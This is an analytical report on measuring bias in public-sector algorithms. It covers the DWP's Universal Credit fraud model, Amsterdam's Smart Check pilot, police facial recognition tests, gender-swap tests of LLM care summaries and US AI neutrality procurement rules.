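So somebody has to choose which measure matters most. An honest claimant has most reason to care about the false positive rate, because it is the chance that the model flags someone who has done nothing wrong. A manager with a limited number of caseworkers will probably look at precision first.

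### Significance and size

The model in the example referred 394 requests in one group and 488 in the other. A significance test checks whether chance alone could plausibly explain that gap. The usual method, which the DWP also uses, is to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the ratio and see whether it includes 1.

With 10,000 requests per group, the interval for the referral disparity of 1.24 runs from about 1.09 to 1.41. It excludes 1, so the gap is statistically significant. With 1,000 requests per group and the same referral rates, one group would have about 39 flags and the other about 49. The ratio would still be 1.24, but the interval would run from about 0.82 to 1.87, so the gap would no longer be significant.

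The gap is the same size in both tests, but the amount of evidence differs. A department that tested 1,000 people per group could accurately report "no significant difference" even though group B's real referral rate might be nearly double group A's.

In very large samples, even a small difference between groups can be statistically significant. If a model referred 3.0% of one group and 3.1% of another, with 500,000 requests in each, the difference would be statistically significant even though the second group's referral rate is only 1.03 times the first's.

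The DWP therefore also tests the size of a disparity, using the four-fifths rule. The department calls a ratio "notable" if it is below 0.80 or above 1.25. The example's referral disparity of 1.24 would be statistically significant but not notable, though five more flags in group B would raise it above 1.25. The cut-off is a convention, and it doesn't account for how many people a gap affects or how much a referral harms them.

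### The February 2024 analysis

The DWP began using the model in 2021–22, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. An internal analysis from February 2024 gave the first detailed look at how the model affected different groups. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis under freedom of information rules.

According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, the 11-page document reported statistically significant referral and outcome disparities for every characteristic the DWP had analysed: age, disability, marital status and nationality. The DWP had redacted the details, so readers could not tell which age groups or nationalities the model referred more often, or whether disabled people fared better or worse than others. Officials said the redactions were to stop people gaming the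 system.

The DWP had expected some referral disparity for age and disability because it linked these characteristics to a higher rate of Universal Credit payments. If that means larger sums, the model may have been scoring larger requests as riskier. That would explain the disparity, but it could still be unfair to honest claimants who qualify for more money.

The DWP did not analyse race, sex, sexual orientation or religion. It still reported no immediate concerns of unfair treatment, reasoning that its safeguards, above all a human decision, apply to everybody. But these safeguards do not measure bias in the model. A careful caseworker may well prevent a wrong refusal, but the DWP would still not know whether the model sends more women than men to that caseworker.

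### The July 2025 assessment

The DWP published a full set of ratios for the first time in July 2025. The ratios cover requests that the model scored between 1 April 2024 and 31 March 2025. If a claimant had made several requests, analysts picked one at random so that nobody was counted twice.

| Group | Comparator | Referral disparity | Outcome disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
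| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

All of these sixteen ratios differ significantly from 1 except the outcome disparity for non-UK nationals. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in sixteen tests at this level, so it cannot account for the pattern.

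The DWP advises caution about the figure of 49.24 because people aged 66 and over made up only 0.1% of the data. They can normally get Universal Credit only through a younger partner or after moving from tax credits. The small sample makes the exact figure unreliable, but the disparity is still statistically significant, so the sample size does not explain it.

The ages also come from the dates of birth that people gave in their applications, so a fraudster who gives a false date of birth counts towards the age group they claimed. The DWP stresses that its ratios do not imply that any group is more likely to commit fraud.

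The results are mixed by the DWP's own standard. It found the two ratios consistent for claimants under 35, couples and people who had reported an illness. The model made more referrals for claimants aged 45 and over, and a smaller share of those referrals were correct. The DWP concluded that the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect" for these ages. It also judged the result for non-UK nationals inconsistent, because the model referred them more than twice as often but its referrals were correct about equally often.

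The consistency standard is rather lenient, because it depends mainly on whether the ratios are above or below 1. Couples pass because both their ratios are below 1. But the ratio of 0.24 means that a referral of a couple was only about a quarter as likely to be correct as a referral of a single claimant. That is almost as poor as the result for people aged 66 and over, which the DWP said needed further attention.

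### What happens to honest claimants

The assessment doesn't include false positive rates, which would show how often the model flags honest people in each group. They can be roughly estimated using assumed figures for UK nationals. If the model refers 100 of every 10,000 requests from UK nationals and a quarter of those referrals are correct, 75 are wrong. The published ratios then imply 227 referrals per 10,000 requests from non-UK nationals, of which about 55 are correct and 172 are wrong.

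On these figures, an honest non-UK national is about 2.3 times as likely to be flagged as an honest UK national. The result barely changes if the assumed precision is 10% or 50%. So the nearly equal outcome ratio of 0.97 does not rule out a much heavier burden on honest foreign claimants.

Whether that is unfair depends on the measure of fairness. If caseworkers' decisions are right, detected fraud was more than twice as common in requests from non-UK nationals as in those from UK nationals, and a flag was about equally reliable for both groups. The result is fair if equal reliability is enough, but not if honest people should face the same risk of a check regardless of nationality.

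The evidence of bias is stronger for older claimants. In the worked example, a higher base rate raised both the referral rate and the precision. Claimants aged 55 to 65 had more referrals but lower precision, which a higher base rate alone cannot explain. Under the same assumption about the comparison group, honest claimants aged 55 to 65 are roughly three times as likely to be flagged as those aged 35 to 44.

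### Groups the DWP could not measure

Age was the only legally protected characteristic in the 2025 assessment. Claimants can choose whether to answer questions about ethnicity, religion and other characteristics when they apply. The DWP uses this data only if at least 70% of people have answered, and fewer than 70% of the claimants referred by the model gave a usable answer.

The rule has a sound statistical basis. Suppose a model flags 400 of 10,000 requests from each of two ethnic groups, so there is no disparity. Among people who are not flagged, 75% in both groups state their ethnicity. Among those who are flagged, 75% do so in the first group but only 50% in the second. The recorded referral rates would be 4.0% and 2.7%, and an analyst would report a ratio of almost 1.5 when the true ratio is 1. Missing answers could just as easily hide a real gap. In this example, about three quarters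 of all claimants state their ethnicity, and the problem is visible only in the lower response rate among flagged claimants, which is 62.5%.

However, a sound reason for leaving out a statistic does not show that the model is fair. Amnesty International argued in evidence to Parliament that the DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination" (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). "Untestable" is probably too strong. The DWP could survey a random sample of flagged and unflagged claimants and follow up those who did not reply, or make a higher response rate a condition of launching the next model.

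The DWP also could not look at combinations of protected characteristics, because it had data on only one. It acknowledges that a gap it measured for one characteristic may come from an overlap with another. If older claimants were more likely to be foreign nationals, for instance, part of the age gap might be due to nationality.

### Proxies

The other three comparisons in the table use characteristics that the DWP does not regard as protected. It argues that a joint Universal Credit claim is different from marriage, since a couple may live together without marrying, and that a reported illness may not meet the legal definition of disability. It also classes nationality as unprotected, which is a narrow reading because the Equality Act 2010 defines race to include nationality.

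The DWP's analysis from a year earlier, in February 2024, had instead described age, disability, marital status and nationality as protected characteristics, and reported a disparity for all of them. The 2025 wording is more precise about what the data can support, but it also allows the DWP to report results for nationality, illness and couples without finding that any protected characteristic except age is affected.

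An analyst might use proxies for a group to measure bias, but a model's inputs can also contain proxies, and these can create a disparity even if the model has no information about the group itself. Suppose a model with no record of nationality flags 10% of requests from people with a newly opened bank account and 2% of all other requests. If half of foreign nationals and one in ten UK nationals have a new account, the model will flag 6.0% of the foreign nationals and 2.8% of the UK nationals, a ratio of 2.1.

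The example is invented, since the DWP keeps the real inputs secret, but it shows why deleting a sensitive field is a weak safeguard. A tester has to measure the outputs for each group, which requires knowing who belongs to which group. If a department refuses to record nationality because it wants to be fair, it can't check whether its model treats people of different nationalities fairly.

### Where the base rates come from

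A government that says a group has more referrals because it has more fraud needs to know how much fraud there is in each group. Past investigations are a poor guide to this. Suppose 3% of requests are fraudulent in each of two groups of 10,000. Investigators check 1,000 requests from the first group and 2,000 from the second, chosen at random, and find 30 and 60 frauds. Dividing these counts by 10,000 makes the second group look twice as fraudulent, but only because investigators checked twice as many of its requests.

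Dividing by the number of cases checked would fix the problem in this example, but only because the investigators chose cases at random. Investigators normally pick cases that look suspicious, so the share they find fraudulent depends on which signs they consider suspicious and how well those signs predict fraud in each group.

The DWP trained the model on older claims that a fraud investigator had already judged, according to its data protection impact assessment for the system. The assessment lists the risk that historic data may contain "socially constructed biases, inaccuracies and mistakes". The DWP responded by testing the model extensively, which led to improvements, but redactions hide much of the detail.

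Random checks give a better estimate. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) explains that the DWP takes statistical samples of several benefits each year for its national statistics. The DWP estimated that fraud accounted for 6.8% of Universal Credit spending in 2025–26, down from 8.0% the year before. That is a share of money across the whole benefit, so it can't be used as the share of advance requests that are fraudulent. For advances, the DWP estimated that fraud and error in 2024–25 came to between £0 and £60 million of the £0.8 billion paid out, or 0% to 7.5%. This range is so wide that nobody can say with confidence what the rate is for claimants aged 55 to 65.

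Caseworkers already review a random selection of low-risk requests. The DWP could combine these with a random selection of flagged requests to estimate the base rate for each group. If the true rate is about 2%, estimating it to within half a percentage point would take roughly 3,000 randomly chosen requests per group. The DWP has not published the results of the existing reviews by group.

Even random checks depend on caseworkers judging claims fairly. Suppose 25% of the referred requests from UK nationals are fraudulent, and 20% of those from non-UK nationals. Caseworkers catch all the fraud, but they also wrongly decline 5% of the honest UK nationals and 10% of the honest non-UK nationals. They then decline 28.75% of the UK nationals and 28% of the non-UK nationals. The outcome disparity is 0.97, the same as the published figure, even though the model is less accurate for non-UK nationals.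 There is no evidence that DWP caseworkers behave this way, but the outcome measure would not reveal it if they did. Hiding the model's score from caseworkers would not prevent it either, because they can still see the details of the claim. A department could test for it by having a second caseworker review a sample of cases with names, nationality and other identifying details removed.

### Why the DWP kept the model

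The DWP concluded in July 2025 that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" and that it was still reasonable and proportionate to use the model. It promised to retrain the model and then repeat the analysis.

One argument was that claimants are protected because a person makes the decision and they can apply again. These safeguards guard against some wrong refusals, but they don't address unequal exposure to checks. Another was that the delay is short. A median of one extra day is a minor burden for most people, but it may be a serious one for somebody with no money for food. The median also doesn't show how long the longest waits were.

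The DWP also read the statistics for couples and for people who had reported an illness as signs that the model was working. The illness result is more persuasive, because these claimants had far fewer referrals and the honest ones among them were probably much less likely to be flagged than other honest claimants. The couples result has the weakness described above.

The last reason was the model's performance. Caseworkers found fraud 2.9 times as often among flagged requests as in a random sample of all requests. A minister repeated the figure in a parliamentary answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*. The DWP's annex describes the sample as a combination of high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". This presumably means the sample includes the same fraction of each group, since a sample split evenly between the two could not give a ratio above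 2.

A model that is right 2.9 times as often as random selection makes better use of caseworkers' time, but it may still miss most of the fraud. If the random sample is representative, recall, the share of fraud that the model catches, equals 2.9 multiplied by the share of all requests that it flags. The DWP withholds the share flagged, but an upper limit can be calculated from its age table. The model cannot have flagged more than 100% of requests from people aged 66 and over. Their flagging rate was 49.24 times that of people aged 35 to 44, so the model flagged at most about 2% of requests from the younger group. That group is also the largest, and combining its limit with the ratios for the other age groups gives an overall share below about 4%. Recall would then be below about 12%.

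This is a rough upper limit, and it relies on caseworkers' judgements. The DWP also has other fraud controls that may catch what the model misses. But low recall would fit with the savings the DWP reported to Parliament. Trendall reports that the permanent secretary, the department's most senior official, wrote that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, and that the wider set of controls had indirectly prevented considerably more fraud. The DWP did not say whether the savings exceeded the cost of building and running the model.

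The small saving matters to the argument about bias because the DWP's case depends on the tool being proportionate. A department can more easily justify extra checks on honest older or foreign claimants if the checks prevent a lot of fraud. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall's publication that the figures raised questions about whether the tool was proportionate.

### The dispute over bias and secrecy

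Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, drew the opposite conclusion from the DWP's figures. In *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, it described the model as "riddled with algorithmic bias" and called for a halt to any tool with unexplained bias. It said the model had profiled around a million people in a year, and that internal documents showed disparities in several pilot tools as well. It also argued that nationality, relationship status and reported illness were proxies for ethnicity, marital status and disability.

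Big Brother Watch and the DWP disagree partly over what "bias" means. Big Brother Watch applies the word to consistent, statistically significant disparities. The DWP replies that a fraud model will naturally produce some disparities, because fraud is not evenly spread across all types of claim and fraudsters misstate their circumstances. The worked example supports the DWP on this point, since a model with the same error rates for both groups still produced a significant gap in referrals.

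But that defence does not cover the results for claimants aged 45 and over. The DWP itself found that this group was referred more often and that fewer of those referrals were correct. The DWP is right that its nationality data cannot measure ethnic bias, so the assessment provides no reassurance that the model is free of it. Big Brother Watch's demand for a halt is harder to assess because it depends on what would replace the model. Before the pandemic, every claimant who wanted an advance had to see a caseworker face to face, which treated people equally but took more of each claimant's time.

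The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), the watchdog for EU citizens' rights, separately looked into concerns that the model might discriminate against certain nationalities. Its staff met DWP officials, visited a DWP site and saw classified information. The IMA closed the matter in August 2026 with no further action, according to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). It was satisfied that "nationality, or similar, is not a risk factor in the model" and that the model does not increase the risk of disadvantage for the citizens the IMA protects.

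The finding carries some weight because the IMA saw material that the public cannot. It also rules out the crudest form of discrimination, adding points for a foreign passport. The referral disparity of 2.27 remains, because the DWP measured it in the model's output, and other inputs could produce it. "Or similar" may mean that the IMA also looked for close proxies, but its public summary gives no detail and no figures for EU citizens. The IMA's remit covers only citizens of the EU and a few associated countries, whereas the DWP's ratio covers all non-UK nationals. The model could treat EU citizens much like UK nationals and refer other foreigners far more often, or the reverse.

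Critics have struggled to get information about the model. The Public Law Project reports that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded the DWP had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", and that the DWP promised to publish its fairness analyses in its next annual report. In that report, the DWP mentioned an analysis and said it raised no immediate concerns, but left out the results, according to the Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*. In December 2024 a minister declined to publish the equality impact assessment from before the model's launch, arguing that publishing it would make the model less effective against fraud, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2024).

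Requests from the public have been little more successful. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) examined 51 freedom of information requests about the DWP's automated fraud detection. The DWP fully answered seven and partly answered 24. In four cases it released documents only after the requester complained to the Information Commissioner, so others who had asked for the same documents and given up did not get them.

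The DWP's fear of helping fraudsters is reasonable for some of this information, such as a list of the model's inputs, which would be useful to a criminal gang. Even the age table, which the DWP did publish, shows which invented date of birth is least likely to be flagged. The fear is much less reasonable for the overall false positive rate or the number of people who answered the ethnicity question, because neither would help anybody write a more convincing false claim.

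There appears to be no 2026 edition of the statistical annex, so the effect of the promised retraining on each group is unclear. However, the Public Accounts Committee has published the *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July, about an assessment of the model's effectiveness.

In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion staff had upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This may be accurate in a narrow sense, because the advances model refers requests for advances to a caseworker, rather than claims to a fraud investigator. The rest of the answer listed other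 anti-fraud measures and gave no referral or outcome rates for any group.

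## Bias checks by live pilot, image test and changed identity

The DWP published its ratios about four years after it began using the model for advances, so any bias could have harmed honest claimants in the meantime. Amsterdam tried to measure and remove bias in a welfare model before relying on it and then tested the corrected version on real applications.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may ask for bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from a city official in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening. The city wanted to investigate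 fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases.

Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and flagged anyone with a risk score above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, which were a poor match for ordinary applications. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only around 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city admitted that the label was partly subjective.

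Measures of fairness can conflict, so the city had to choose one. It picked the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in that group. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, got the city to run further tests on the data, with these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
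| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

By the city's measure, the false positive share, non-Dutch applicants were about 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. By the false positive rate, which counts only people whose applications were in order, they were 1.7 times as likely. The ratios differ because a smaller share of the non-Dutch applicants in this data had applications in order. The figures imply that 60% of their applications deserved investigation, against 47% of the Dutch ones. Even if the city had made the false positive shares equal, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have been about 1.3 times as likely to be flagged. The choice of measure would matter much less among ordinary applicants, because most people in both groups have nothing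 to investigate.

### Reweighting the data

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which departments rarely do before replacing staff with a model. The caseworkers were biased too, but in the other direction. They more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

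To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data so that some past cases counted more than others. In an invented example, the data has 50 Western applicants, 20 of them investigation worthy, and 50 non-Western applicants, 30 of them investigation worthy. A model trained on this data can improve its score by using anything that correlates with a non-Western nationality. The analyst therefore gives each investigation-worthy case a weight of 1.25 if the applicant is Western and 0.83 if not, so that each group counts as 25 cases. The remaining cases get the reverse weights, 0.83 for Western applicants and 1.25 for non-Western applicants. In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts the label, so proxies for nationality do less to improve the model's score.

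The analyst needs to know the nationality of the people in the training data, but the finished model doesn't use it. The method also assumes that the difference between the groups should not influence the model. That is reasonable if past investigators were prejudiced, but if one group really did make more errors, the weights hide a real difference.

On the historical data, the correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. But it also substantially widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong, and full-time parents, whom the original model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, fared even worse. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still unfair to migrant women.

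Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city said in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better than staff at picking out applications worth investigating.

### What the pilot found

The pilot ran from June to August 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The city had built the model to flag fewer people than the old process, but it flagged more. It was also no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The bias had reversed, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

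The two published accounts disagree about whether a caseworker reviewed the same applications as the model. The Pulitzer Center article says one did, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. Without that comparison, the city could not have told whether caseworkers would have treated the same applicants any better.

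Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The project manager had wanted another 12 months to test and refine the model. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the system, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte. It had expected the system to save €2.4 million a year.

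### Whether the correction failed

The pilot is fairly weak evidence that technical fixes cannot remove bias. Part of the problem was the threshold, though the reversed bias is harder to explain. A model trained on data in which half the cases deserve investigation will tend to flag too many people when far fewer do, and Lighthouse Reports notes that the city could easily have raised the threshold.

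Some of the difference between women and men may be due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A ratio of 1.22 between women and men would then have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 1.6, which includes 1, or no difference. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the interval would only just exclude 1. The city had also never tried to correct for sex, so the result for women is weak evidence of whether reweighting works.

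The result for nationality is more damaging because the city had already corrected for that bias. If the city judged the correction on the same applications that had revealed the bias, it would have looked more effective than it was, just as a model looks better on cases its developers have already seen. The correction may also have worked for applicants in 2021 but not for those in 2023.

Within three months, the pilot's results contradicted both claims in the city's register entry, before the model had screened tens of thousands of people. But the city could have learned some of this at less risk to applicants by having the model score live applications while caseworkers worked as before, without seeing the scores. That would have revealed the excess of flags within weeks. To measure wrong flags, staff could have reviewed a sample without contacting the applicants, though they would have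 found less on paper than in a full investigation.

Critics had objected from the start on grounds that a better pilot result would not have addressed. The Participation Council, a committee that includes benefit recipients, told the city in March 2022 that the experiment was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The decision to stop also put the caseworkers back in charge, although measurements had shown that they were biased too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". He has a point, because a department that rejects a biased model should compare it with whatever replaces it. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

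### Testing a face search on 401 volunteers

A pilot covers only the people who apply, and staff have to decide afterwards which flags were right. With face recognition, testers can avoid both problems by recruiting volunteers and photographing them, so they know who is in every picture.

The UK Police National Database holds about 19 million custody images, which are photographs police take of people they detain. An officer with a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from CCTV, can search these images for a similar face. Police run about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test it commissioned.

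The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score. Any custody image that scores above a set value, the match threshold, can go on a list of candidates, which a trained operator and then an investigating officer check by eye. A false match could make someone in the database a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with.

National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76, who came from agencies for actors and extras and from the Police Cadets. It hid them among about 180,000 real custody images, with about 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups: Asian, Black and White. It then ran two sets of searches:

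- In 3,513 searches, the volunteer's own custody-style photograph was in the database. These searches measured recall.
- In 3,914 searches, the laboratory left that photograph out, so any candidate above the threshold was wrong. The share of these searches that produced one is the false positive rate.

With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold, it also returns candidates for every search for someone who isn't in the database, and all of them are wrong.

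### False matches at each threshold

| | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recall, everyone** | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| **False positive rate, everyone** | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
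| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, about one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database produced a false match, compared with about one in a thousand for a White woman. The exact ratio is very uncertain because the standard error for White women is as large as the rate itself, and the test included only 60 Black women, so the true rate for Black women could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%. But the gap is too wide to be due to chance. Testing by ethnicity alone would have hidden much of it, because the rate for Black men was only 0.4%.

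At 0.90 the software made no false matches, but how often it found people still varied by race. It found 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91% of the White ones and 87% of the Black ones. A missed match can leave a crime unsolved, though it doesn't put an innocent person under suspicion.

The threshold of 0.85 looks like a good compromise. The laboratory judged that the differences in false positives at that threshold were not statistically significant, although the rate was still 1.2% for Black women, compared with zero for White women. With more volunteers, that difference might well have been significant.

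These rates also depend on the size of the database. The real database holds roughly a hundred times as many images as the test one, and each extra image is another chance of a false match. If those chances were independent, a false positive rate of 0.2% would rise to about 19%. The true increase is probably smaller, because false matches tend to cluster on certain faces, and the real database has a different mix of people. The test photographs were also better than most CCTV stills. The test is therefore a good guide to which groups the software confuses more often, but not to how many false matches police get.

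The results also depend on whom police search for. The laboratory reweighted its results to match arrest numbers and concluded that the mix of people in the search images can affect the outcome more than bias in the algorithm does. But its figures for a threshold of 0.70 show that the algorithm's effect is still large. Black women made up 1% of the arrests it used but 9% of the top false candidates, and Asian men made up 7% of the arrests but 27% of the false candidates. White men made up 69% of the arrests but only 29% of the false candidates. The test database held equal numbers from each group, so the real proportions will differ.

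### Why police reversed a fix

According to *Police*, an answer to Parliament by the policing minister (Jones, 2026), the Home Office had the first findings in March 2024 and ministers learned of the bias that October. Drawing on internal documents, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs heard about the problem in September 2024, and that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. A month later the council reversed the order because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

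That figure measures the drop in leads from the change, but not any drop in solved crimes. The higher threshold saved officers' time and spared innocent people if most of the lost matches were false, but it let offenders go unidentified if most were true. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of true matches, but poor CCTV images score lower, so the real loss was probably larger. The police could have settled the question by checking how the investigations ended for a few hundred of the lost matches. The reported documents describe a loss of "operational effectiveness" but include no such check.

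The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the reporters which threshold is in use. The Home Office summary puts recall at the operational setting at over 99%, which suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, based on the laboratory's results. The disparities are large at those thresholds. The summary says the problem affects some groups "in a limited set of circumstances", which understates it if those circumstances include the setting police use every day. According to Parallel Parliament's *Police*, a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces, weighing fairness against the need to find true matches.

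The department's main defence is that people check every match. It says that officers must also look for other evidence before acting, and that police have reissued their training and guidance. The laboratory did not test these human checks, so nobody knows how many false matches they catch or whether they work equally well for every group. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but there is no count of people questioned by mistake.

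An inspection requested by the Home Office has since weakened this defence. Inspectors found that officers had sometimes relied too heavily on possible matches without enough checks, and that forces did not always record their searches, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. The summary also says police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match.

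Outside bodies learned of the bias late. The data protection regulator, the ICO, heard about it only in the last week of November 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The ICO said it was disappointing that nobody had mentioned the bias earlier, despite regular contact. Two leads at the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC) said police had evidently deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

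The Home Office also bought a different algorithm, from the company Idemia, which it says can run with no statistically significant bias at certain settings. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested that algorithm separately and examined differences in false matches at thresholds below 3052, on the software's own scale, and differences in missed matches above 3981. That suggests a safe range between the two. If forces again want more leads and somebody lowers the threshold, the disparities could return.

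A newer version of the old software might have reduced the bias sooner. The database used version 5.5 when 5.9 was current, and the supplier told Biometric Update that later versions had significantly less bias, as reported in *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. In November 2026 the government announced that it would create an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026).

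### Changing only the person's identity

A tester can check an AI tool's summaries of care records for bias by taking one set of case notes, changing only the person's sex or ethnicity, and comparing what the tool writes about the two versions. Any consistent difference must come from the tool, because everything else in the notes is the same. This test doesn't require a match score or a list of false positives, which summaries don't have.

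*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), by Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics, tested whether language models summarise care records differently for men and women. Rickman made a male and a female version of each of the real care records for 617 older people from a London council. Several language models summarised both versions, producing 29,616 pairs of summaries. Rickman compared how positive or negative the language was, which words appeared more often and which themes the summaries emphasised.

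Google's Gemma model showed the largest differences. When the notes described a man, its summaries emphasised physical and mental health problems more and used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" more often. In one example, it described an 84-year-old man as having a complex medical history and poor mobility, but wrote that a woman with identical notes was independent and could look after herself. Meta's Llama 3 showed no differences between the sexes on any of the measures. Both models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the models departments use now, but they show that two models that seem equally suitable can differ greatly in how they describe men and women.

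Councils allocate care by need, so a summary that plays down a woman's problems could lead to her getting less help. The study did not measure whether this happened. A social worker might ignore the summary if they know the woman, or read nothing else if they have a heavy caseload. To find out, a council could show each version of the summary to different social workers and ask how many hours of care they would approve.

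Suppose a tester compares 500 pairs and finds that the word "complex" appears only in the male version in 40 pairs and only in the female version in 20. The other 440 pairs agree and can be set aside. If the tool treated the sexes alike, the remaining 60 would split like coin tosses, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would happen only about 1% of the time. But a tester who checks 1,000 words will find some differences by chance, so it helps to choose the important words in advance. Summarising the same notes several times also shows how much the wording varies when nothing has changed.

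The DWP could not measure bias by ethnicity because too few claimants had stated theirs. Changed-identity tests avoid this problem because the tester assigns the identity. Ethnicity is still harder to change than sex. Swapping "Mr" for "Mrs" and "he" for "she" covers most of what a record reveals about sex, but ethnicity can show in a name, a language, a diet or a place of worship, so changing only the name tests only how the tool responds to names.

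The method also misses bias already in the notes. If care staff write less about women's pain, both versions of a woman's record will lack that detail. The method would reveal little about Smart Check, which had no sex field to change, even though its errors differed between men and women.

Any department with a summarising tool could run this test on its own records, and would need little more than computing time and someone to read a sample of the pairs. None of the six criteria the Government Digital Service published for GOV.UK Chat compares answers to different groups of people. Chatbot users may give fewer personal details than a care record contains, but they can still mention a pregnancy, a visa or a religion.

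### Bias as a lack of political neutrality

US federal policy also uses "bias" to mean slanting a model's answers towards a political view. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The White House Office of Management and Budget turned it into purchasing rules that December, in memorandum M-26-04. Language models that agencies buy must be truth-seeking, meaning they answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. They must also be ideologically neutral, which the order describes as not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example.

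The memorandum relies mostly on documents. At a minimum, an agency should obtain the supplier's acceptable use policy, a factsheet on the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. An agency can also ask how the supplier trained the model, what standing instructions the model runs under and how it scored in tests for bias. The memorandum sets no pass mark, so two agencies could reach different decisions from the same results.

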